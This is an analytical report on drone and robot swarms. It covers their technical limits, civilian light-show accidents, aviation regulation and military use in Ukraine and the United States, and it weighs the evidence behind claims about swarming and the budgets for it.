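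Short links between neighbours are also harder to jam. In open air, a signal from a drone 50 metres away arrives 400 times stronger than one sent at the same power by an operator a kilometre away, so a jammer has to be much stronger or closer to drown it out. Small groups that fly close together benefit most, but Kegeleirs and Birattari point out that many proposed uses would spread robots thinly over a large area, whereas laboratory swarms are usually dense.

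Information spreads slowly through a swarm when each robot communicates only with its neighbours. If 100 drones fly in a ten-by-ten grid and each receives messages only from those next to it, a report from one side takes nine rounds of messages to reach the other. At two rounds per second that takes four and a half seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers nearly 70 metres. In the meantime, drones on the far side may search ground that others have already covered or fly towards a target that no longer exists. If the group splits in two, neither half can tell whether the other has crashed or gone out of range. Keeping formation is much less demanding. The ten quadcopters near Bordeaux lined up although each responded to only two others.

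Video puts more load on a radio link than position reports do. RUSI notes that high-definition links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so operators need relays on the ground or in the air. Many Ukrainian pilots avoid radio by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Nobody can jam the cable, but it connects the drone only to its pilot, so it does little for a swarm.

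### Weight, power and onboard computing

A robot that communicates less has to do more computing on board, which requires a better processor. On a flying robot, this soon reduces flight time. For a given set of rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly in proportion to weight^1.5. If a 500-gram drone can hover for 20 minutes, adding 100 grams of computer and sensors raises the required power by about 31%, which cuts the flight to about 15 minutes. A bigger battery restores some of the lost time but also adds weight.

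The onboard computer also draws power. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that its program for spotting small objects in drone images processes 24 images per second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, while drawing up to 11.4 watts. The paper cites 20 images per second as the usual minimum for flight below 30 kilometres an hour. A drone that needs 100 watts to hover would lose about a tenth of its flight time to powering the computer.

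Object detection slows sharply when the software processes higher-resolution images. *SDG-Track* (2025) tested five sizes of YOLO11, a widely used object detector, on the same computer. The smallest handled about 121 images per second at 640 by 640 pixels but 24 at 1920 by 1080. The second largest dropped from 49 to 6.7, and the largest ran out of memory. At 6.7 images per second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves about three metres between images.

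Yet a drone often needs the sharper image, because a distant truck that is 12 pixels wide in the full picture shrinks to 4 when the software reduces the width from 1920 pixels to 640. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) found that image resolution affects detection accuracy more than anything else. *SDG-Track* solves part of the problem by running a large detector a few times per second while a faster program follows the object in between. Werner and colleagues switched to a smaller detector, which cut the time per image from about 300 milliseconds to 100. The smaller detector was enough for red flags, which are easier to detect than a camouflaged vehicle.

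### How well onboard software recognises objects

Steckler writes that the top object detectors available on edge devices, meaning computers on the robot itself, perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. This figure probably comes from comparing small and large models on a benchmark, not from a field test. Steckler's source appears to be *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* by Sapkota and Karkee (2025), which reviews the YOLO family of detectors and compares their scores on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The smallest model in the YOLO26 series scores 40.9, which is 29 percent lower than the largest model's 57.5.

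If so, the 30 percent is the gap between the scores of a small and a large program on the same ordinary photographs. It doesn't measure how well either performs when a drone vibrates, flies through rain or searches for a tank under a net. The small program doesn't necessarily miss 30 percent more objects, because the score also depends on false alarms and how accurately the software outlines each object.

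The gap can also be narrowed. In *SDG-Track*'s tests, the largest YOLO11 model ran at 29 images per second at the lower resolution, fast enough for slow flight. A drone that can carry a Jetson Orin Nano may therefore avoid some of the loss, though a cheaper one might not. Specialising can also improve small models. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers got much greater accuracy on drone footage from several small models, each trained for a particular kind of image, than from one general-purpose model.

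Those models need suitable training examples, which are scarce. The self-driving car company Waymo has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and Steckler notes that nothing comparable exists for unfamiliar battlefields. Civilian robots have the same problem. A company that builds uncrewed ships told him that these ships still detect whales and dolphins less well than people do, because they have so few examples to learn from. Ukraine has an advantage over most countries because its defence ministry lets approved companies train their software on labelled combat footage.

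Federated learning lets a group of drones learn from more examples than any one of them collects. Each drone trains on its own images and shares only the changes to its model, which a computer combines into a common version. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) found that this raised the smallest YOLO26 model's score on drone images by about 53% compared with training on one drone's images. The gain is large partly because one drone had so little to learn from, and federated learning can't supply examples that no drone has seen.

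An enemy will try to deceive the software that drones use to recognise targets. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, plywood guns, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. CSIS reports that AI spots some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but that such tricks also confuse the software, so developers keep retraining it on new footage. Software that correctly recognises a tank may still be unable to distinguish a working one from one already destroyed, and Steckler says that models capable of more complex reasoning take far too long to run on a drone's computer.

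### What AI-assisted navigation achieved in Ukraine

For attack drones, onboard vision has been most useful in the final approach, where the radio link often fails. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The software provides terminal guidance, so a pilot still chooses the target.

These figures come from interviews. CSIS says several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but it doesn't describe a trial comparing the two kinds of drone under the same conditions. Some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance systems. CSIS also says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. Highly skilled pilots told CSIS they already succeed in 30 to 50 percent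 of missions, so for them the improvement would be closer to a doubling. A large benefit is plausible because the software addresses a well-known cause of failure, but its size is uncertain.

Success here means that the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

The figures also concern single drones, so they don't measure how well a group coordinates. Four drones with the same software, flying into the same fog or towards the same decoy, would often fail together. If each drone succeeds 75 percent of the time, the chance that four drones sent at the same target will all fail is therefore higher than the 1 in 256 it would be if their failures were independent.

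### What has eased since 2025

Onboard recognition has improved most clearly. CSIS reports that by March 2025 the distance at which Ukrainian drones could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The object-detection model YOLO26 was released that September, and Sapkota and Karkee report that it runs up to 43% faster on ordinary processors. Guidance modules are cheap enough to put on a drone that will fly only once. CSIS gives a price of $50 to $100 for one made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, and Steckler gives $300.

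Radio links are also improving. RUSI reports that new equipment is extending high-definition video to ten kilometres and beyond, far enough for most drone attacks in Ukraine, and that better software is making mesh networks more efficient. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its drones can now navigate by camera at heights of up to 300 metres, whereas they were once limited to below 30 metres because too few details on the ground were visible from higher up.

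Flying low over unfamiliar ground without satellite positioning is still difficult, as the Bavarian competition showed, and featureless walls were still a research problem in November 2026. Ordinary cameras still fail in smoke and fog. Batteries limit endurance, although RUSI says hydrogen fuel cells could increase it several times over.

How soon these problems ease depends greatly on a robot's size. Steckler thinks large aircraft, such as the uncrewed companions that the American company Anduril is building for fighter jets, will soon be able to carry all the computers and sensors they need. Small, expendable drones still need significant breakthroughs in software, batteries and efficient computing. He suggests that armies may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones, whereas most plans for swarms call for machines that are cheap, numerous and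 autonomous.

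## Civilian use: what is deployed and what holds it back

Kegeleirs and Birattari wrote in June 2025 that nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. They meant robots that coordinate in a decentralised way, and in that sense the statement still seems to hold in late 2026, even though civilian operators rarely face an enemy who jams their radios. Civilians run very large groups of robots, but the well-documented ones are centrally controlled fleets or several robots under one operator. Some company may be using a decentralised swarm without advertising it, since customers pay for moved boxes or sprayed fields and seldom ask how the robots coordinate.

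### What companies and public services use

Warehouses have the most robots. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had put its millionth robot to work. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that plans traffic across the whole fleet, which the company expected to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. The product is mature, but staff still pack orders and deal with stuck or broken machines.

On farms, one person can fly several spraying drones. In early 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a single pilot to fly three heavy drones from the Texas company Hylio. Spraying needs little coordination, because the pilot can give each drone its own part of the field. Inspection companies also sell systems that let one person control several drones. Percepto, whose drones are kept in weatherproof boxes at industrial sites, announced a US waiver in 2024 that let one remote operator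 supervise up to 30 of them. Drones that inspect separate sites do not need to react to each other.

Parcel delivery is growing too. In June 2026 Wing announced that it would expand its drone delivery service with Walmart to seven more US cities (Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, 2026). The drones share airspace and must keep apart, but each carries its own parcel to its own address. If one breaks down, a dispatcher can send another to make the delivery, without any negotiation between drones.

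Wildfire work and search and rescue fit the idea of a swarm much better, but they are at an earlier stage. GAO's wildfire example describes what a swarm might do, not a service that a fire brigade can buy. For search and rescue, Kegeleirs and Birattari doubt that a swarm is the best stand-alone solution. They suggest robots could find victims or make a rough map and pass the information to human rescuers. That would be useful even if the robots couldn't move rubble or treat anyone.

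Rescuers can learn little from laboratory work. In foraging experiments, which are meant to represent collecting and delivering objects, the robots typically don't carry anything. A robot drives to one marked area and then to another, and the researchers count this as a delivery. This is a reasonable way to study coordination with cheap machines, but it leaves out grasping, dropped loads and blocked paths, which a customer would have to pay someone to solve.

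### Why central control usually wins

When two warehouse robots following only local rules enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends, they meet in the middle and one has to back out. If other robots have queued behind both of them, neither can. A central planner avoids this by reserving the aisle for one robot and holding the other outside. If six robots are about to arrive at the same packing station, the planner can also slow four of them down before a queue forms, whereas a robot that senses only its neighbours can't detect the queue until it joins it.

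The planner needs an accurate map, up-to-date positions and a reliable network, and a warehouse owner can provide all three. The owner can put markers on the floor, keep people out of the robots' area and add a backup server. Kegeleirs and Birattari point out that changing a site to suit the robots is often more practical than making the robots flexible enough for any site. If the network fails, a wheeled robot can stop, which delays work but rarely hurts anyone.

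Once the owner has paid for all this, decentralised coordination adds little. It keeps working if a controller fails, but that matters less when there is a backup, and its less efficient routes cost money every day. According to Kegeleirs and Birattari, people in industry often regard the principles of swarm robotics as impractical compared with powerful centralised systems, and that judgement seems correct for a mapped building.

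Decentralised coordination compares better when the link to the planner is poor. Suppose that a planner's routes are ideal, and that drones coordinating among themselves waste a fifth of their flying time by covering the same ground twice. If the link works 95% of the time and the centrally planned drones wait whenever it drops, they do 95% of the ideal work and the decentralised group does 80%. If hills and smoke reduce the link to 60%, the decentralised group gets a third more done. In practice, a drone that loses contact can continue with its last orders, so the real break-even point is below 80% link availability, though those orders go out of date quickly when a fire front is moving.

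Decentralised coordination would therefore be easiest to justify in a large, changing area with no installed equipment, such as a wildfire, a flooded district, a collapsed mine or the seabed. But individual robots also work worst in such places. Smoke obscures their cameras' view, mines have no satellite signal, and small drones run out of battery quickly. A customer who needs a swarm for these conditions first needs robots that can each cope with them. This probably explains more of the lack of deployments than any weakness in the coordination methods.

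Price is also an obstacle. A fire service can start work immediately with one good drone and a trained pilot, but a swarm is only useful once it has enough robots to cover the area faster than that drone. Kegeleirs and Birattari regard the lack of affordable, robust and modern robots as a major barrier. Cheap research models have noisy sensors and unreliable motors, and the capable ones are too large or expensive to buy by the dozen.

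### Light shows and what goes wrong

Drone light shows, such as the record flight over Sichuan, are a commercial service and the largest groups of aircraft that civilians fly. Accident investigators have described some of their failures in detail, so the shows provide unusually good evidence of how large groups behave near crowds.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* explains how one drone light show system works. Before the show, the crew loads each drone with a list of timed positions and light colours. The drones then follow their lists independently, sometimes only 1.5 metres apart. They have no sensors for avoiding each other, so safety depends on each being in the right place at the right time. Ordinary satellite positioning is not accurate enough for this, so a fixed receiver nearby supplies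 corrections that reduce the error from metres to centimetres. A pilot and a copilot supervise the fleet from a computer on the ground.

On 14 July 2023, this system failed over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 15.6 knots, about 29 kilometres an hour. The crew last measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level, and the pilot remarked that nobody had measured the gusts higher up. The ground computer displayed the wind affecting the drones in flight, but the pilot didn't know about that display and the software had no wind alarm.

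Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 were out of position. Another 78 drifted out of position in the next half minute. The programme nevertheless moved the drones out over the water, where the wind was more than twice their limit and they collided. The pilot ordered them to hold position, but about 40 seconds later the computer began to lose contact with them, and in the next 20 seconds it lost contact with almost 400. Of the 500 drones, 427 went into the harbour, and divers recovered 236.

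Recalling the whole group would probably have caused many more collisions, because the drones couldn't detect each other. The pilot had spent much of the last half hour before the show moving it to clear a boat's mast, while the client waited to hear whether it would go ahead. The ATSB concluded that a heavy workload had affected the pilot's decisions. The operator now sends up single drones to test the wind, requires two approved pilots at every show and has set several points at which the crew can cancel.

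The drone-show accident over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 happened in light wind. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew restarted the fleet shortly before the show because some drones did not accept their launch data. Two of the 500 drones still had faults, and the crew removed them. The rest took off without the file containing their final flight paths, and with the show rotated by 7 degrees. That rotation shifts a drone that is 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres.

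The drones collided as they moved to their first picture. About 48 came down, and one flew towards the audience and hit a child in the face and chest. ABC News reported that the seven-year-old boy needed surgery and that thousands of people were watching. The rotation had brought the geofence, a software boundary that drones must not cross, too close to the crowd. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. The pilot let the other drones finish, judging that trying to stop them in mid-air would be more dangerous.

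Radio signals are the suspected cause of two other accidents. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a show over Hong Kong's harbour. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang report in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* that a senior Tourism Board official put the damage at HK$1 million (about US$127,500) or more. According to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, the Tourism Board said an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking. That finding is compatible with jamming, which requires no access to the drones' software.

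On 25 May 2026, 89 of 1,000 drones fell during the Vivid Sydney festival. Most landed in the water, but six hit boardwalks and a bridge, as Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. Nobody was hurt. Mejias and Roberts write that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". The ATSB (2026) lists the data link among the accident's categories, but this classification is not a finding. The ATSB planned to publish its conclusions in the last quarter of 2026.

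| Show | Drones in the air | Drones that fell | Cause given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2018 | About 100 | 46 | GPS jamming | Tourism Board statements |
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | 427 | Wind above the drones' limit | ATSB final report |
| Orlando, 2024 | 498 | About 48 | Missing flight-path file and rotated show | NTSB preliminary report |
| Sydney, 2026 | 1,000 | 89 | Radio interference | Press accounts; ATSB investigation |

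These four accidents can't give an accident rate without a count of all shows flown, but they illustrate how large groups fail. If each of 500 drones had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a show, the group would lose one drone every two shows on average and almost never lose ten in one show. The Melbourne show lost 427 because all the drones met the same wind. Spare drones, often presented as a swarm's great advantage, give little protection against a cause that affects every drone.

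Decentralised coordination would have helped in some of these cases. In Orlando, drones that could detect their neighbours might have stopped before colliding, although the rotated show would still have been too close to the audience. In Melbourne, avoidance software could not have given the motors enough power to hold position in the wind. In Hong Kong, the drones could not have shared useful positions because their receivers were jammed. Cameras or lasers would make the drones less dependent on satellites, but would add cost and weight to a 725-gram aircraft that operators buy by the hundred.

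Deciding not to launch can be more effective. In September 2024 the organisers of a National Day drone show in Hong Kong cancelled it after finding, before the start, that interference prevented the drones from positioning themselves accurately. The Hong Kong Government's *Celebration of National Day* notice attributes the interference to the weather and rules out human involvement, so operators have to prepare for lost signals even where an attack is unlikely.

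Mejias and Roberts argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing in-flight failures and pay much less attention to what an aircraft should do after one. A failing autonomous aircraft has to find possible landing sites, choose the least dangerous and reach it, perhaps with a damaged motor. Landing a swarm is harder still, because a hundred drones may all choose the same empty patch of ground.

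### Aviation rules

In the US, the FAA's rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, limit how far a drone can fly by requiring a pilot or a chain of observers to keep it in sight. They also bar one person from piloting more than one drone at a time. An operator needs a waiver to exceed either limit, and the Orlando show had one.

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) argues that the sight requirement suited the simple flights regulators expected in 2016 but seriously limits disaster work, where the affected area may extend for dozens of miles. If an observer can follow a small drone for a kilometre in each direction, checking 50 kilometres of power line takes 25 observers. Under those conditions, a utility would save little labour by flying ten drones instead of one.

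Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would cover deliveries, farming, surveying and public safety, among other uses, at heights of up to 400 feet. Smaller operations would need a permit, while those with larger fleets or heavier and faster aircraft would need a certificate and face closer oversight. A flight coordinator would replace the licensed pilot, watching the aircraft and intervening if necessary. The training company Pilot Institute says one coordinator could monitor several drones.

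The proposal would help swarms less than single drones, because the FAA would still review plans to fly multiple drones case by case. A company could get approval through a standard process to inspect a long pipeline with one drone, but would need individual review to send ten that divide the work. The proposal would also prohibit flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts, sporting events and crowded parks.

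Even this partial change is late. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which had been under White House review since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026), but the FAA missed the deadline (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). One disputed provision would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this subject in January, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Industry officials quoted by Aviation Week regard the rule as a starting point for commercial growth.

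A fixed limit on the number of drones per operator would be simple to enforce but hard to justify. Commercial UAV News describes a NASA-funded working group that started with the ratio of operators to aircraft but found it too crude, because the safe number depends on how busy the airspace is, how large an area the drones cover and what the operator has to do. For example, thirty drones on separate, fenced sites may need less attention than three above a town.

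The European Union regulates drones according to risk. Flights beyond the pilot's sight generally fall into its "specific" category, for which an operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Britain kept this structure when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority introduced a new method of risk assessment in April 2025. Kegeleirs and Birattari report that drone swarms typically need waivers or exemptions and that the requirements vary considerably between countries. A company approved in one country may therefore have to seek approval again in another.

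They attribute much of regulators' and operators' reluctance to uncertainty about what a swarm will do and the difficulty of explaining its decisions. A centrally planned fleet is easier to inspect because every flight path can be examined before take-off. For a swarm, the inspector has to rely on a set of rules and test results, and nobody can check every formation those rules might produce. Inspecting a plan does not ensure that the drones will follow it, however. In Orlando, the crew had permission to fly and a finished show, but the drones took off without the right file.

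Evidence about public acceptance is limited. Kegeleirs and Birattari suggest that military drones and dystopian films may make people more sceptical, but they cite no survey that measures the effect. But event organisers can lose confidence quickly. After the Sydney accident, the festival cancelled all its remaining drone shows and replaced them with fireworks.

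## Military use: what has been fielded, tested and bought

Armies can accept drone losses that a festival organiser could not, because many of their small drones are designed to crash. They also have a stronger reason than warehouse owners to want drones that coordinate among themselves, because enemies jam their radios. Even so, the best-documented drone groups that have divided up a task in combat, all in Ukraine, usually had three drones and never more than eight.

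### Swarmer's missions in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software in about 2024 to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of a night attack by three drones. In such attacks, the operator marks an area to search and tells the drones to attack once they have located a target. One drone scouts the area, identifies the target and plots a route. The others follow and decide when to release their bombs. The drones are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

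No other public combat report comes closer to describing robots that decide among themselves. The few drones in the group took different roles and coordinated over short distances, which made them less vulnerable to jamming. A person chose the area, and software found the target inside it. It is unclear from the published description whether the operator confirms each target before the attack or gives the order in advance and leaves the rest to the drones.

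One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight at once, while the 25-drone flights were only tests.

The software also reduces the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. If the nine were three ordinary crews of three, a three-drone mission still needs one person per drone. With eight drones, each person handles between two and three. That is a large saving for an army short of pilots, but far from one soldier directing a hundred aircraft. The drones also cost more than ordinary ones, which offsets part of the saving.

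Swarmer advertises a much larger total. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, put the number of operations using the software at more than 70,000 in September 2025, according to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*. By May 2026 its US chief executive was citing more than 100,000 combat missions by nearly 50 military units (MarketBeat, 2026). According to the company's description for investors, reproduced by Renaissance Capital, drones equipped with Swarmer's operating system flew these missions at "varying degrees of autonomy", depending on what each user wanted. A single drone under a single pilot could count as one mission.

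Swarmer has not said how many of the missions involved a group. If all 50 units had flown 100 group missions each, the total would be 5,000, a twentieth of the advertised figure. The company sold shares to the public in March 2026, so it had a commercial reason to quote the larger number. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026) gives revenue of only $309,920 for 2025, nearly all from one customer. This suggests that no army had yet bought the software in quantity, although many units at war could be using it if they got it cheaply or free.

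### How far definitions explain the dispute

Some of the sceptics are describing the same facts as Swarmer. Tollast's finding for RUSI that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale is consistent with a few thousand small-group missions. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, so 5,000 missions with three drones each would equal less than two days of drone deployments. Militarnyi likewise calls the system's combat use tactical and far short of hundreds of machines across a large battlefield.

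Steckler judges that swarming is still immature, that swarms are themselves vulnerable to electronic warfare, and that each still operates under at least one pilot's control. He also cites the head of The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, who called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. That company sells autonomy for individual drones, so it isn't a neutral source either.

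Colonel Pavlenko's remark that swarming software "is not combat proven yet" is harder to reconcile with the company's account. His definition requires a strike without operator involvement, and Swarmer's operator sets the search area and orders the attack, so he may not count these missions. But "combat proven" is also a judgement about results. Pavlenko heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's armed forces and has no software to sell, and he made the remark ten months after the report of the three-drone attack. He may not know about every unit's experiments, but his doubts deserve more weight than the manufacturer's mission count.

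The evidence supports the claim that some Ukrainian units fly small coordinating groups of drones, but not that these groups fight better than the same number of skilled pilots. The most useful test would compare the hits and losses of crews flying three drones with the group software against those of crews flying three of the same drones separately, under the same jamming. Nobody appears to have published such figures.

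### What Ukraine is scaling up

Ukraine's government wants to spread a simpler technology. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, front-line troops are using it to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

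This is single-operator, multi-platform control. The drones follow routes that software has planned for all of them and don't need to coordinate with each other, and a person handles the hardest part of each flight. The drones take off one after another, so they arrive a few minutes apart and one operator can land them in turn. If ten arrived together, nine would have to wait and use up their batteries.

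The ministry reports that one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its deliveries within a month. It doesn't say how many drones the battalion flew, how many deliveries it had made before, or whether it also received more aircraft and crews. The technology probably helped, since cargo pilots spend most of their time at the controls on long flights, but it may not account for the whole increase.

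### Operation Spiderweb and Russia's raids

The two most spectacular uses of drones in the war, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases and Russia's night raids, involved far more drones and much less coordination.

President Zelensky said that Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones and as many operators, so the attack did not save labour as swarms are supposed to. RUSI traces much of the drones' software to open-source code that hobbyists and companies had improved over nearly two decades.

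The operation relied on surprise, which is hard to repeat. Militarnyi points out that a single strike can destroy strategic aircraft without giving an army a lasting capability, because the enemy now understands the method. A swarm that could navigate to a base on its own and divide the parked bombers among its drones would be easier to use repeatedly, but nobody has demonstrated one.

Russia repeatedly attacks Ukraine with Shahed-type drones, which its factories build by the thousands each month. Planners mix them with unarmed decoys and vary their routes and heights, so that defenders have to deal with many aircraft at once and waste ammunition on the decoys. Pavlenko told Rozouvan that Ukraine faces a "combination attack" at least once a week, in which Shaheds fly alongside jet-powered drones and ballistic missiles. Some of the weapons carry radios that form a mesh network for command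 and control.

Small differences in speed are enough to cause the staggered arrivals that Pavlenko described. If two drones take off together and one flies at 180 kilometres an hour while the other, against slightly more wind, flies at 170, they will be almost four minutes apart after 200 kilometres. If the drones shared their locations, the faster ones could slow down so that they all arrived together. According to Pavlenko, Russia also struggles to attack an area at long range with more than ten piloted drones at once. RUSI mentions evidence that Russia's salvos of hundreds are less efficient than smaller ones, because its planners lack software that lets one team direct many aircraft.

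The mesh radios could eventually change this, since drones that can relay orders can also relay reports of losses. If drones began taking over the targets of others that defenders had shot down, that would suggest Russia had moved from salvos to swarms. Faster drones would not suggest this, because a jet engine gives defenders less time to react but does not help drones coordinate.

### From Perdix to the trials of 2026

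Large groups of drones that coordinate have existed for a decade, but only on test ranges. In 2006, experiments with a few drones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took weeks to plan and relied on a ground computer to feed the drones data. By 2015, according to RUSI, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station. In late 2016, American F-18 fighters released about a hundred small fixed-wing drones called Perdix. The Pentagon said that each Perdix communicated with all the others and that the group had no leader, a description that almost exactly matches Kupriienko's definition of a swarm.

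The OFFSET programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 flying and driving robots in a city. By the end of the programme in 2021, one operator had directed 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon BBN, one of the contractors. The operator chose a tactic and the software assigned robots to carry it out.

Neither project led to a swarm that American soldiers use in combat. The demonstrations showed that a hundred machines could share a task when engineers had prepared the site and the aircraft and no enemy was interfering. A front-line unit has to do the same with whatever drones survived the previous day, under jamming that changes from week to week. Replacing a hundred aircraft after every failed attempt would also have cost far more in 2016 than it would now, because suitable onboard computers had only just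 appeared.

Auterion's Maryland demonstration in 2026 used only five drones, but was closer to a weapon that an army could buy. The operator had marked a spot for each drone, so the drones did not have to divide targets among themselves. The demonstration tested whether one person could time a strike by several aircraft. An American project on clearing mines remotely has also launched 20 drones from a single ground robot, which could save the drones' batteries by carrying them closer to their work.

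| Case | Robots | How they coordinated | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer in combat | Usually 3, up to 8 | Drones exchanged information and took different roles | The search area and the order to attack |
| Ukrainian cargo flights, 2026 | Not published | Software planned routes for the whole group | The destination; a person also flew the last minutes |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | 117 | A plan made in advance | The targets; people also did most of the flying |
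| Russian raids | Often hundreds | Routes and timing planned in advance | The targets and routes |
| Perdix, 2016 | About 100 | Drones exchanged information, with no leader | The mission |
| OFFSET, 2021 | 130 real, 30 simulated | Software assigned robots to tasks | The tactic |
| Auterion, 2026 | 5 | Each drone steered to its own spot | The tank and the five spots |

The evidence from China and Israel is thinner. RUSI notes that some scenarios in which large groups of Chinese drones attack Taiwan draw on pre-programmed light shows. A 2017 test is more relevant. Chinese state media reported that the state company CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones together, beating the Perdix record. But China has not fought a war since then that would show outsiders whether its forces can use such a group.

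Israel's reported use of a swarm in combat predates Ukraine's. In 2021, New Scientist and Israeli newspapers reported that the army had used a swarm of small drones to find targets in Gaza that May. The reports gave few details about how the drones coordinated, so they could describe either a swarm or several drones controlled by one unit whose operators shared information.

### What the United States promised, received and budgeted

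The American record is the easiest to follow because Congress publishes budgets. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which was to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, Steckler reports. Most were Switchblades, small one-way attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Even if Replicator had met its target, it would mainly have given the military many individual drones rather than swarms.

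Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procedure. The programme had no budget of its own, because the Pentagon's leaders hoped to avoid new bureaucracy. It had to use money from the army, navy and air force, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers on it may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge them. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its warhead.

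Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), got $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of that request was in the regular budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority.

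In August, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) found that none of the defence bills released by three of the four responsible committees addressed the Pentagon's $350 billion reconciliation proposal. The House Appropriations Committee provided $1 billion for DAWG, matching the regular budget request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objected to paying for drones and other priorities through "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's draft moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding. Drones would get only part of that sum, which covers the whole defence department and includes $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield.

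Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding in October. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, lists this separately from a $53.6 billion budget request for drones, but notes that the documents don't establish whether the two overlap. They may well overlap, because subtracting the $1 billion in the regular budget from the original $54.6 billion leaves exactly $53.6 billion. Adding the two figures to get more than $100 billion probably counts much of the money twice.

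| Part of the $53.6 billion request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against uncrewed systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, software that lets machines work together, is the item closest to swarming and accounts for about a twelfth of the request. If Congress approved that amount, it would be about twenty times DAWG's entire 2026 budget, so the Pentagon is serious about coordination even though it plans to spend far more on increasing the number of machines.

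After a competition in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Ukraine uses about that many in a week. The winner of the programme's first round, a Ukrainian design called the Shrike 10 Fiber, receives its pilot's orders through a fibre-optic cable, so it can already work under jamming without any swarming software. It scored 99.3 out of 100 in tests that included ease of use and speed of production.

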